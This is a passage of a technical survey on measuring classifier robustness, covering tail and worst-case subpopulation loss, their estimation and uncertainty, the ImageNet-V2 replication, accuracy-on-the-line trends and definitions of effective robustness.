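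The example suggests that an evaluator can make zero-one loss useful by training several models with the same recipe. Each image then has an error frequency between 0 and 1, and the tail mean of those frequencies does contain new information. It is high if every model misclassifies the same images and lower if different models misclassify different images.

Graded scores can have a milder version of the same problem. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to measure rare failures of software agents, finds that when imperfect outcomes are rarer than the tail fraction, the tail average moves exactly with the overall average. Cross-entropy loss is never exactly zero, but if a classifier's loss is negligible on 97% of a test set, its tail loss at α = 10% is nearly ten times its average loss. On an easy test set, α therefore has to be small for tail loss to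 add information beyond the average.

### Worst-case subpopulation loss

The worst 10% of images may have nothing in common, and some may just be mislabeled. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) restricts the search to subpopulations defined by chosen attributes, such as the region and year of a satellite photograph. Worst-case subpopulation loss is the highest expected loss on any such subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data.

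To state this exactly, let Z stand for an image's attributes, P for their distribution in the data, and μ(z) for the expected loss on images with attributes z. A subpopulation with attribute distribution Q is allowed if P is a mixture of Q and some other distribution Q′, with Q's share a at least α:

P = a × Q + (1 − a) × Q′

The worst allowed Q contains only the attribute values with the highest expected losses. Worst-case subpopulation loss is therefore also a tail mean, but it is taken over the expected losses μ(Z) instead of the losses on single images.

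Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, ten from each of ten combinations of region and year. In one combination, five photographs have a loss of 1.0 and five have a loss of 2.0, so the average is 1.5. In each of the other nine, nine photographs have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 4.0, so the average is 0.49. The plain tail loss at α = 10% is 3.8, the average of nine losses of 4.0 and one of 2.0, and the ten photographs in the tail include one from each combination. The worst-case subpopulation loss is 1.5, the average for the one combination where the model does badly on every photograph.

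Averaging the loss over images with the same combination of attributes reduces the influence of any single odd image. In this example, a photograph with a loss of 4.0 instead of 0.1 raises the average of its combination, which has ten images, by only 0.39. An odd image can still change the average substantially if its combination contains very few others.

The choice of attributes determines how cautious the measure is. If the attributes identify every image and its label, worst-case subpopulation loss is the same as tail loss. If the only attribute is region, for example, the measure can miss a weakness that depends on two attributes. Li and colleagues found that a satellite image classifier performed similarly across regions and similarly across years, but its performance varied substantially across combinations of region and year.

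### Estimating the expected loss

Li and colleagues estimate μ(z) because they can't observe it directly. Each image supplies only one loss, and an exact combination of longitude, latitude, year and cloud cover may occur only once. They split the labelled images into two parts and fit a regression model on one part to predict the loss from these attributes. They use the model to predict the loss on each image in the other part, and average the highest fraction α of the predictions. To correct this average, they add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses on the images with those predictions. They then swap the parts, repeat the procedure and average the two results.

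If the predicted losses in the tail average 4.0 and the actual losses on the same images average 4.6, the corrected estimate is 4.6. The estimate is essentially the average actual loss on the images for which a regression model, fitted on other data, predicts the highest losses. This is close to finding the worst group on one half of a test set and scoring it on the other half. If the regression model misses the worst subpopulation, the estimate will tend to be too low because it is computed on an easier one.

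Li and colleagues checked the method on artificial data for which they could compute the right answer, 0.647 at α = 30%. Their estimates approached this value as they increased the data from 1,000 to 256,000 examples.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) presents a similar method, in which the user also chooses variables whose distribution must stay fixed. Li and colleagues argue that the method's correction is faulty because it doesn't allow for error in the estimated cutoff. In medicine, *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes a search for the worst subset of a given size as the first step in finding groups of patients for whom a model does badly.

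An evaluator with no particular α in mind can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case average loss stays within it. In the example with 100 photographs, suppose the maximum is 1.0. The worst 20% consists of the bad combination and one of the others, and its average loss is 0.995, so the smallest acceptable size is about 20%. A more robust model would have a smaller minimum size.

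### Choosing a model for future satellite photographs

Li and colleagues tested whether their measure could identify the model that would do best on later data. They used the satellite photographs from WILDS, which have 62 classes. They trained the models on 76,863 photographs taken up to 2013, chose a model using another 11,483 from the same period (in-distribution, or ID, data), and checked the choice on 22,108 from 2016 to 2018 (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data). The attributes were longitude, latitude, region, year and cloud cover, and some runs also included the class label.

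Three of the four models were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. DenseNet ERM was trained as usual to minimise average loss. DenseNet IRM had the same architecture, but its training also penalised features whose relation to the label differs between data sources. DPN-68 had a different architecture. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, averaged the parameters of two versions of CLIP, weighted 60% to the original and 40% to one fine-tuned on the satellite photographs. Li and colleagues chose that mixture because its ID accuracy was close to that of the other models.

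| Model | ID accuracy | ID loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy, Africa | Later loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

The models had similar ID accuracy, from 59% to 61%. An evaluator choosing by average ID loss would have picked DenseNet IRM, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case subpopulation loss on the same photographs, and its lead grew as α shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT also had the highest accuracy and lowest loss on the later photographs. The difference was largest in Africa, where its loss was 3.08 and the other models' losses ranged from 4.46 to 5.61.

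This is one comparison of four models, only one of which had CLIP's pretraining on 400 million captioned images. Li and colleagues got the same result in two smaller comparisons, which matched ResNet-18 and VGG-11, an older convolutional network, with CLIP mixtures of about the same ID accuracy and average loss. At α = 10%, the worst-case subpopulation loss was 5.05 for ResNet-18 and 3.47 for its CLIP counterpart, and 6.07 for VGG-11 and 3.54 for its counterpart. The CLIP models were also more accurate on the later photographs, by five and three percentage points respectively. But these comparisons were also between CLIP and networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they don't show whether the measure can rank models of the same family.

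The main test has a more serious problem. CLIP WiSE-FT's average ID loss was originally 1.6, well below that of every other model. Li and colleagues changed its temperature until its average loss matched the worst of the others, so that average loss would give it no advantage. Without that change, an evaluator using average loss would also have picked CLIP WiSE-FT.

Raising the temperature probably also improved CLIP WiSE-FT's results in the tail, because it reduces the loss on confident errors. The figures for Africa suggest this. CLIP WiSE-FT's accuracy there was 18 points lower than on all the later photographs, but its loss was only 0.24 higher. DenseNet ERM's accuracy was 20 points lower, and its loss was 1.91 higher. A classifier that gave all 62 classes equal probability would be right less than 2% of the time, but its loss would be 4.13 on every photograph, which is lower than the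 loss of all three ImageNet-based models on the African photographs.

Li and colleagues attribute part of DenseNet ERM's poor tail performance to overconfidence when it is wrong. They also found that their regression underestimated the most extreme losses, and did so more for the ImageNet-based models, which would make the measured gap too small. Accuracy doesn't depend on temperature, and CLIP WiSE-FT is still the most accurate model in Africa, at 38% against 31% to 33% for the others. Choosing CLIP WiSE-FT was therefore right, but the losses exaggerate its advantage. Fitting every model's temperature on the same in-distribution images before computing tail losses would make the comparison fairer.

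### Choosing α

The choice of α depends on how large a shift the evaluator wants to guard against. If no kind of image is likely to become more than five times as common, an α of 20% is small enough. Li and colleagues suggest basing α on the smallest group that the model must serve well. In a data set for predicting drug doses, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the patients, so Li and colleagues suggest an α of 5%.

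The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a third model, C, has a loss of 0.10 on nine images and 2.00 on the tenth. Its average loss is 0.29, lower than model A's 0.37, but its average loss on the worst 10% of images is 2.00, compared with A's 1.00. C has a higher tail loss than A when α is below 60% and a lower one when α is above 60%. A plot of tail loss against α would show this crossing, but the tail loss at a single α would not.

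Because of such reversals, an evaluator who tries several values and reports only one can make either model look better. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on testing software agents before companies deploy them, requires evaluators to fix the tail fraction, the loss function and the acceptable limit before anyone looks at the held-out results.

A very small α can also describe a shift that would never happen. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which the unconstrained worst case is a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. It proposes instead to specify how particular parts of the data could change, such as how often doctors order a test, and to search for the worst case within realistic limits. This requires more knowledge of the application than choosing α does.

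A fairly large α can still reveal a problem. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) describes a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The test inputs came from several artificial distributions with the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6. The average margin on the worst 20% of inputs was positive for every distribution except the t-distribution, which produces more extreme values, even though the network's typical results there were acceptable. These inputs were random variations rather than real handwriting, so the test gives little information about how often such failures would occur in use.

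### Sampling error in small tails

A tail contains only a small part of the test set, so tail loss is less precise than average loss. If t is the loss at the edge of the tail and s is the standard deviation, over all n images, of max(0, L − t), the standard error is approximately:

standard error = s / (α × √n)

As an example, suppose that the probability a classifier gives the labelled class is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average cross-entropy loss is then 1. For a test set of 1,000 images, the formula gives these results:

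| α | Images in the tail | True tail loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 100 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 10 | 5.61 | 0.45 |

The losses of two such classifiers on their worst 1% of images could easily differ by 0.5 by chance. With 50,000 images, as in ImageNet's validation set, the standard error for the worst 1% would be 0.06.

For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sampling error that is proportional to 1/α, so the limit is ten times as high for the 1% tail as for the 10% tail. In the table, the error is only about three times as high. Futami and Fujisawa show that for losses between 0 and 1, replacing one image changes the tail loss by at most 1/(α × n), or 0.1 when the tail has ten images. With cross-entropy, this change has no limit. An image whose correct class is given a probability of one in a million has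 a loss of 13.8, which adds 1.38 to the average of a ten-image tail.

Tail loss estimated from a finite sample also tends to be slightly too low, a bias that appears in the simulations in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016). The bias arises because the formula uses the cutoff t that gives the smallest value on the sampled images, and that cutoff fits them slightly better than it fits the whole population. In the example above, the true tail loss for the worst 0.1% is 7.91. With 1,000 images, the estimate is the largest loss, which averages 7.49. The lowest of several group accuracies has the opposite bias and makes a classifier look worse than it is.

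The bootstrap is a simple way to show the uncertainty. The procedure in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) draws a new sample of the same size from the observed losses, with replacement, and recomputes the cutoff and the tail loss. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serves as a confidence interval. But no resample can contain a loss larger than the largest in the test set, so the interval will miss rare failures that the test set does not include.

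Bootstrap intervals for small subsets can be very wide. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) evaluates chest X-ray classifiers on 1,500 test images, focusing on rare findings. One classifier missed 82% of these findings in the age group where it did worst, with a 95% interval from 50% to 100%.

If the largest losses are extreme, an evaluator can fit a smooth curve to the losses above a threshold and calculate the tail loss from the curve. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) describes a version of this method that can be much more accurate than the plain tail average, but only when extreme losses are common.

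### Guaranteed upper limits

Someone who must show that a classifier is safe enough may need an upper limit on its tail loss that holds with a stated probability. To compute one, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, sort the losses on a validation set. For each loss, they calculate a minimum for the share of the whole population with a loss no larger than that. They set the minimums low enough that all of them hold together with, say, 95% probability. These minimums define the most pessimistic distribution of losses consistent with the data, and the tail loss of that distribution is the upper limit.

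One calculation gives valid limits for every α at once, so the evaluator can examine several values of α without weakening the guarantee. To compare m models, Snell and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error by m. The limit on tail loss is finite only if the loss has a known maximum, which rules out ordinary cross-entropy but not the Brier score.

Such limits are often far too high for small samples. With 200 images, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that at most about 1.5% of the population has a loss above the largest one observed. If α is 5%, those images could make up nearly a third of the tail, and a cautious evaluator has to assume that they all have the maximum possible loss.

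Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, obtain tighter limits by considering the particular test images instead of the whole population. They use 200 calibration losses to divide the range of possible losses into 201 intervals. If the 500 test images come from the same distribution, every way of dividing them among the intervals is equally likely. The method simulates many divisions, sets each test loss to the top of its interval, and takes a high percentile of the resulting tail losses as the limit.

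Shi and colleagues tried this on two tasks. A ResNet-50 listed all the objects in everyday scenes from COCO, and another network outlined polyps in medical images. The loss was the share of objects or polyp pixels that the network missed. Lowering the network's threshold reduces that loss but adds false detections, so they aimed to keep the tail loss just below a target.

On COCO, two older methods met the target in all 1,000 repetitions, but their tail loss differed from the target by about 0.33 on average, and the network listed about seven objects per picture. The new method met the target in 95.9% of repetitions, with an average difference of 0.08 and about three objects per picture. A method based on a large-sample approximation met the target in only 84.1% of repetitions, too few to satisfy its guarantee. Results on the polyp images were similar. All these guarantees assume that calibration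 and test images come from the same distribution, so they don't apply to shifted data.

### Missing labels

More images won't make tail loss precise if the hardest ones have no labels. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) gives an example in which an evaluator knows the labels of 25% of cases, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always answers 0 and the other always answers 1, so each is wrong on half of the labelled cases. If every hidden label is 0, the first predictor is wrong on 12.5% of all cases and the second on 87.5%. Under zero-one loss with α = 50%, their tail means are 0.25 and 1. If every hidden label is 1, the values are reversed.

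Image test sets can have the same problem when their builders discard pictures that annotators couldn't identify or agree on. The tail loss then describes only the remaining pictures, and could be much lower than the tail loss on all the pictures the classifier would be given in use.

For binary predictions, Mansouri assumes a limit on how far the odds of each outcome can differ between labelled and unlabelled cases with the same known features. This gives a range of possible tail losses instead of a single value. To narrow the range, an evaluator can pay for the labels that would reduce it most per unit of cost. These are for cases where the outcome is uncertain and the predictor's loss would be much larger under one outcome than the other. In a test with loan records, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed cutoff,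 compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random.

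## Do gains in average accuracy carry over to shifted data?

Across many models and several kinds of shift, the model with the highest average accuracy on ordinary test images nearly always does best on shifted ones too. When this holds, much of the extra work of measuring tail loss or worst-group accuracy is unnecessary. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet-V2, which Recht and colleagues built partly to test whether years of tuning models on the same ImageNet images had improved accuracy only on those images.

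### The drop on ImageNet-V2

To make the new set as hard as the old one, Recht and colleagues matched the two on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its class. At least ten workers judged each candidate photograph, and workers also judged part of the original validation set. For each class, Recht and colleagues then drew ten new images with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the original images. For example, if 40% of a class's original images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images came from that range.

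Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most of the models on the shifted test set. PNASNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed between the original and shifted sets. AlexNet stayed 64th, ResNet-152 stayed 21st, and PNASNet moved from first place to third.

Sampling error of about one point can't explain a drop of this size. If tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. But Recht and colleagues found this relationship:

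ImageNet-V2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of slightly more than a point on ImageNet-V2. On a similar replication of CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.69 points for each point on the original. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's accuracy on the old images by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder.

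### How the matching made the new set harder

Recht and colleagues measured an average selection frequency of 73% for the new images and 71% for the originals, so the new images should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that these figures were misleading.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select an image. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates came almost straight from Flickr and included many poor matches. If a new candidate scores 0.75, chance has probably raised its score above its true frequency. An ImageNet image with the same score is more likely to have a true frequency above 0.75. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which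 are still fair even though their record matches that of two-headed coins.

They also give a simple model of the bias. If n workers judge each image, the new set is a mixture of two distributions:

share with the intended frequencies = n / (n + c)

share with the frequencies of unfiltered candidates = c / (n + c)

The constant c depends on the spread of the candidates' true frequencies. In one of their illustrations c is 4, so the share of the new set that is no better than the unfiltered pool would be 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

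Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image in ImageNet-V2 and in part of ImageNet. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet images and 80.7% for the new ones, the reverse of the original order. Both figures are higher than before, probably because they screened the workers for reliability. The bias also appears in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

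To estimate the drop without the bias, they reweighted the ImageNet-V2 images to match ImageNet's selection frequencies. With the new 40-worker frequencies, this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise in those frequencies lowered the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the true frequencies lowered it to 3.6 (±1.5). By that last estimate, the bias accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

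Even the remaining 3.6 points may be partly an artefact. The model does not account for differences in how readily workers select images. The original images had also passed an earlier selection by ImageNet's workers, which the new images had not, before the later workers judged both sets.

After the reanalysis, 3.6 points is a better estimate than 11.7 of the accuracy models lose on new photographs of the same difficulty, though their scores on ImageNet-V2 don't change. The corrected slope between old and new accuracy is 1.01 ± 0.09. This removes the evidence that accuracy rose faster on the new images than on the old ones, but it still indicates that gains carry over about one for one.

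### Accuracy on the line

A straight line can't describe the relationship at every level of accuracy. The formula above predicts a negative score on ImageNet-V2 for any model below 18% on ImageNet, and only 91% for a model that scores 100%. Researchers therefore rescale both accuracies before fitting the line. One choice is the logit, or log-odds, which Xu and colleagues also used for people's accuracy. Another is the probit, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Both scales stretch differences near 0% and 100%.

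Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a log-odds line to Recht and colleagues' results:

logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

The table compares the two formulas on five models, with all figures in percentages. Fisher vectors are a method from before neural networks dominated image classification.

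| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Straight-line prediction | Log-odds prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 25.8 |

The log-odds line predicts the four neural networks to within 0.3 points, and it is much closer than the straight line for Fisher vectors.

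The pattern gets its name from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which tested it on more than 3,000 trained models. The paper measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10.2 is a later replication of CIFAR-10.

| ID data | OOD data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
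| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs, 2002–2013 | Satellite photographs, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera traps | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images moved it only along that line. For the satellite photographs, the OOD score is accuracy in the worst region, so worst-group accuracy can follow the trend too.

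Taori and colleagues had found similar lines for ImageNet models on natural shifts, with R² near 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet.

Even with a high R², the line may not predict how two good models will compare on ImageNet-V2. The models tested ranged from very weak to very strong, and a line can account for nearly all of that variation while missing individual models by a percentage point. NASNet was fourth on ImageNet, 0.4 points behind the closely related PNASNet, but the two tied at 72.2% on ImageNet-V2.

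### Where the line is weak

The tumour-detection task from WILDS is the clearest exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals, accuracy on tissue from the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one.

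Miller and colleagues offer a partial theory of when to expect a line. They imagine two classes whose images form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds and changes their spread. For a linear classifier whose training data gave no information about the direction of the shift, they prove that:

probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy)

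The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ. A classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy has a probit of 2. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, the probit falls to 1.4, which corresponds to 91.9% accuracy.

Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Noise of equal strength in every direction therefore changes the shape of the clouds of data points as well as their size, and in the theory this can disrupt the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 that varies between directions in the same way as the images do. R² rose to 0.93, from 0.44 with equal-strength noise. The theory doesn't explain why some other shifts produce a linear relationship and others don't.

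Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can produce a negative correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data. A line fitted to models' accuracies on a whole shifted test set can also hide subsets on which models more accurate on the original data do worse.

### Effective robustness

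If most models follow a line, a high score on shifted images may only reflect high accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure a model's distance above the line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy

By the log-odds formula above, a model that scores 72.5% on ImageNet should score 60% on ImageNet-V2. If it scores 68% instead, its effective robustness is 8 points. A second model that scores 85% on ImageNet and 75% on ImageNet-V2 is almost on the line, so its effective robustness is about zero. The second model is still the better choice for pictures like those in ImageNet-V2, because it gets more of them right.

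For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in a model's OOD accuracy after a modification meant to make it more robust. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for small, deliberate pixel changes, shows why both measures matter. In a test that took the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than the ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line mainly because their accuracy on ordinary frames had fallen so far.

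Of the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, few were clearly above the line that predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on the standard test set. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and the examples they list had an effective robustness (distance above the line) of only 1.1 to 2.1 points. But one network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

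Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't follow a single linear trend against ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level scores rise steeply. The trend bends because ResNet-50 was used to filter the dataset's images, so a single line fitted to all the models would give misleading values for effective robustness.

Some recent papers use "effective robustness" for a different quantity. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy and notes that the two definitions conflict. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, call a similar measure the effective robustness ratio and describe it as suitable for comparing models with roughly similar ID accuracy.

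That condition matters because the ratio changes along the line. AlexNet and PNASNet are both within 0.2 points of the log-odds prediction for ImageNet-V2, so neither has notable effective robustness in the original sense. But their ratios are 0.78 and 0.87, which would make PNASNet look considerably more robust.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Ponnock trained small vision transformers to copy another network's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image draws on the others. The ratio rose with training length (correlation 0.978), but the relationship was negative when Ponnock recalculated the results as distances from a fitted line. Readers who meet the term in a new paper need to know which definition it uses.

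### Why models might fall on a line

A line would be easy to explain if all models found the same images hard. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this kind. Each image has a difficulty d, each classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − d), where Φ converts a probit back into a probability. If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

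probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

For any one test set, the rescaled accuracy is a linear function of skill, so the rescaled accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. Suppose σ is 1 in both sets and the mean difficulty is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A classifier with a skill of 1.2 would score 80% on the first set and 69% on the second, and one with a skill of 0.2 would score 56% and 42%. These scores are close to those of real networks on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

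Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from a testable assumption about dominance probability, which they define for any two models as the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If this probability is zero for every pair, each model gets right every image that any less accurate model gets right, so the images have the same order of difficulty for all the models.

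Suppose three such models score 60%, 70% and 80%. Then all three get the same 60% of the images right, only the better two get another 10% right, only the best gets a further 10% right, and all three fail on the last 20%. After a mild shift, the first three shares might be 50%, 9% and 11%, giving accuracies of 50%, 59% and 70%. A straight line through the first and third models predicts 60% for the middle one, only one point above its accuracy of 59%.

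The shift must also be limited. If the shares became 50%, 40% and 0%, the accuracies would be 50%, 90% and 90%, far from a line. Mania and Sra therefore assume that no combination of right and wrong answers becomes much more or less common. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the shares fell by at most 31% and rose by at most 38%, apart from allowances of under one percentage point. They prove that, under these limits, the middle of three models scoring 60%, 70% and 80% can be at most 5.5 points off the line.

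Limiting the shift isn't enough to keep models near the line if their errors are independent. Under the same limits, the middle model's accuracy could fall to 57% while the weakest model's rose to 65%, which would put the middle model 16 points off the line.

Mania and Sra checked the assumption on 66 ImageNet models by measuring dominance probability, the share of images that the weaker of two models gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. It was below 9% for every pair of models and below 5% for 76% of pairs. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent errors, it would be 14%. The assumption is therefore roughly right for these models, although the proof uses a dominance probability of exactly zero. Even 5% amounts to 2,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

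### Pretrained models that leave the line

This explanation implies that a model well above the line should misclassify different images than other models do. Andreassen and colleagues tested this on Big Transfer (BiT) models, a family of large convolutional networks. The main ones had been pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. The team fine-tuned the models on ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after every pass through the data.

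Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 peaked partway through fine-tuning and then disappeared. Networks trained from scratch had almost none at any point in training. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets produced higher peaks.

At its peak, the best BiT model had much higher dominance probabilities with the standard models than those models had with one another. Andreassen and colleagues also examined the 4.8% of ImageNet images that no standard model classified correctly. The effectively robust model with the highest ID accuracy classified 10% of them correctly, or 237 images, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern when they inspected them all. These images add little to accuracy because they make up less than 0.5% of the validation set, but they suggest that images rank differently in difficulty for this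 model than for the standard models.

However, a different order of difficulty doesn't guarantee effective robustness. A fine-tuned CLIP model had higher dominance probabilities than standard models but almost no effective robustness. So although low dominance probabilities help keep models on the line, a model with high ones isn't necessarily above it.

The models lost effective robustness during fine-tuning even though their accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 kept rising. By the end, their ImageNet-V2 accuracy was what the line predicts for models with their ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, they kept some of their effective robustness.

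Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness, including continuing to train on the pretraining images. In one test, the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% as it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing in ImageNet images kept that accuracy at 63% but did not help preserve effective robustness, so forgetting is probably not the main reason it disappears.

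Captions aren't necessary for high effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's and used a BiT model without fine-tuning. It had about as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

### Whose data count as in-distribution?

Effective robustness depends on which test set is used to measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy. ImageNet is the obvious choice for a model trained on it, but CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, so ImageNet is itself somewhat out of distribution for CLIP.

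Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the test set used to predict accuracy on shifted data can change which models seem more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. When they predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were generally above the ImageNet models' trend line and seemed more robust. When they predicted it from accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models seemed more robust.

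For example, suppose a model from each group scores 60% on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC model probably has lower ImageNet accuracy because it didn't train on ImageNet. Its predicted ImageNet-V2 score is then lower too, which makes it look more robust. If the prediction is based on accuracy on the YFCC test set instead, the ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason.

Shi and colleagues propose using both reference sets at once. With x and y as a model's accuracies on the two sets, they fit a plane instead of a line:

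logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b

Effective robustness is a model's actual OOD accuracy minus the accuracy predicted from its results on reference test sets. In a test on CIFAR-10.2, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but only 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a reference. The addition also reduced the average prediction error over all 148 models from 2.2 points to under 1.0. The gains of CLIP-like models on shifted ImageNet sets also shrank when more than one reference was used, so much of their apparent robustness may come from using ImageNet as the only reference.

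The method has practical limits. Shi and colleagues had to make the YFCC test set by matching captions to class names automatically, so some of its labels are probably wrong. They compare only two training sets at a time, because each additional one requires many more trained models. An evaluator also needs a sample of the training data, which the makers of many commercial models don't release.

Feuer and colleagues compare average accuracy over several shifted sets, rather than using the fitted line, when training data differ. On a task with 100 ImageNet classes, they report that an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. This is further evidence that captions aren't essential, at least on a task with few classes and training data chosen to fit them.

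### Current models

Scores on the shifted sets have risen a lot. *TuringViT* reports a zero-shot average of 83.6% over ImageNet and five shifted sets, slightly higher than PNASNet's score on ImageNet alone in Recht and colleagues' tests. The comparison favors the newer model, since some of the shifted sets have far fewer classes than ImageNet.

Distribution shifts still matter despite the improvement. Every architecture that Hekler and colleagues tested, old or new, lost substantial accuracy on ImageNet-A.

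Among the best models, a higher ImageNet score no longer reliably means a higher score on every shifted set. For example, TuringViT scores higher than SigLIP2-L on ImageNet but lower on three of the shifted sets. This could not happen if both models were on the same rising line for each of those sets. The two models were trained on different data, so Shi and colleagues' warning about using ImageNet as the only reference applies here. TuringViT's developers also removed blurred and low-texture images from its training data. This may have removed some drawings, which would fit the model's weaker results on sketches, but that is only a guess.

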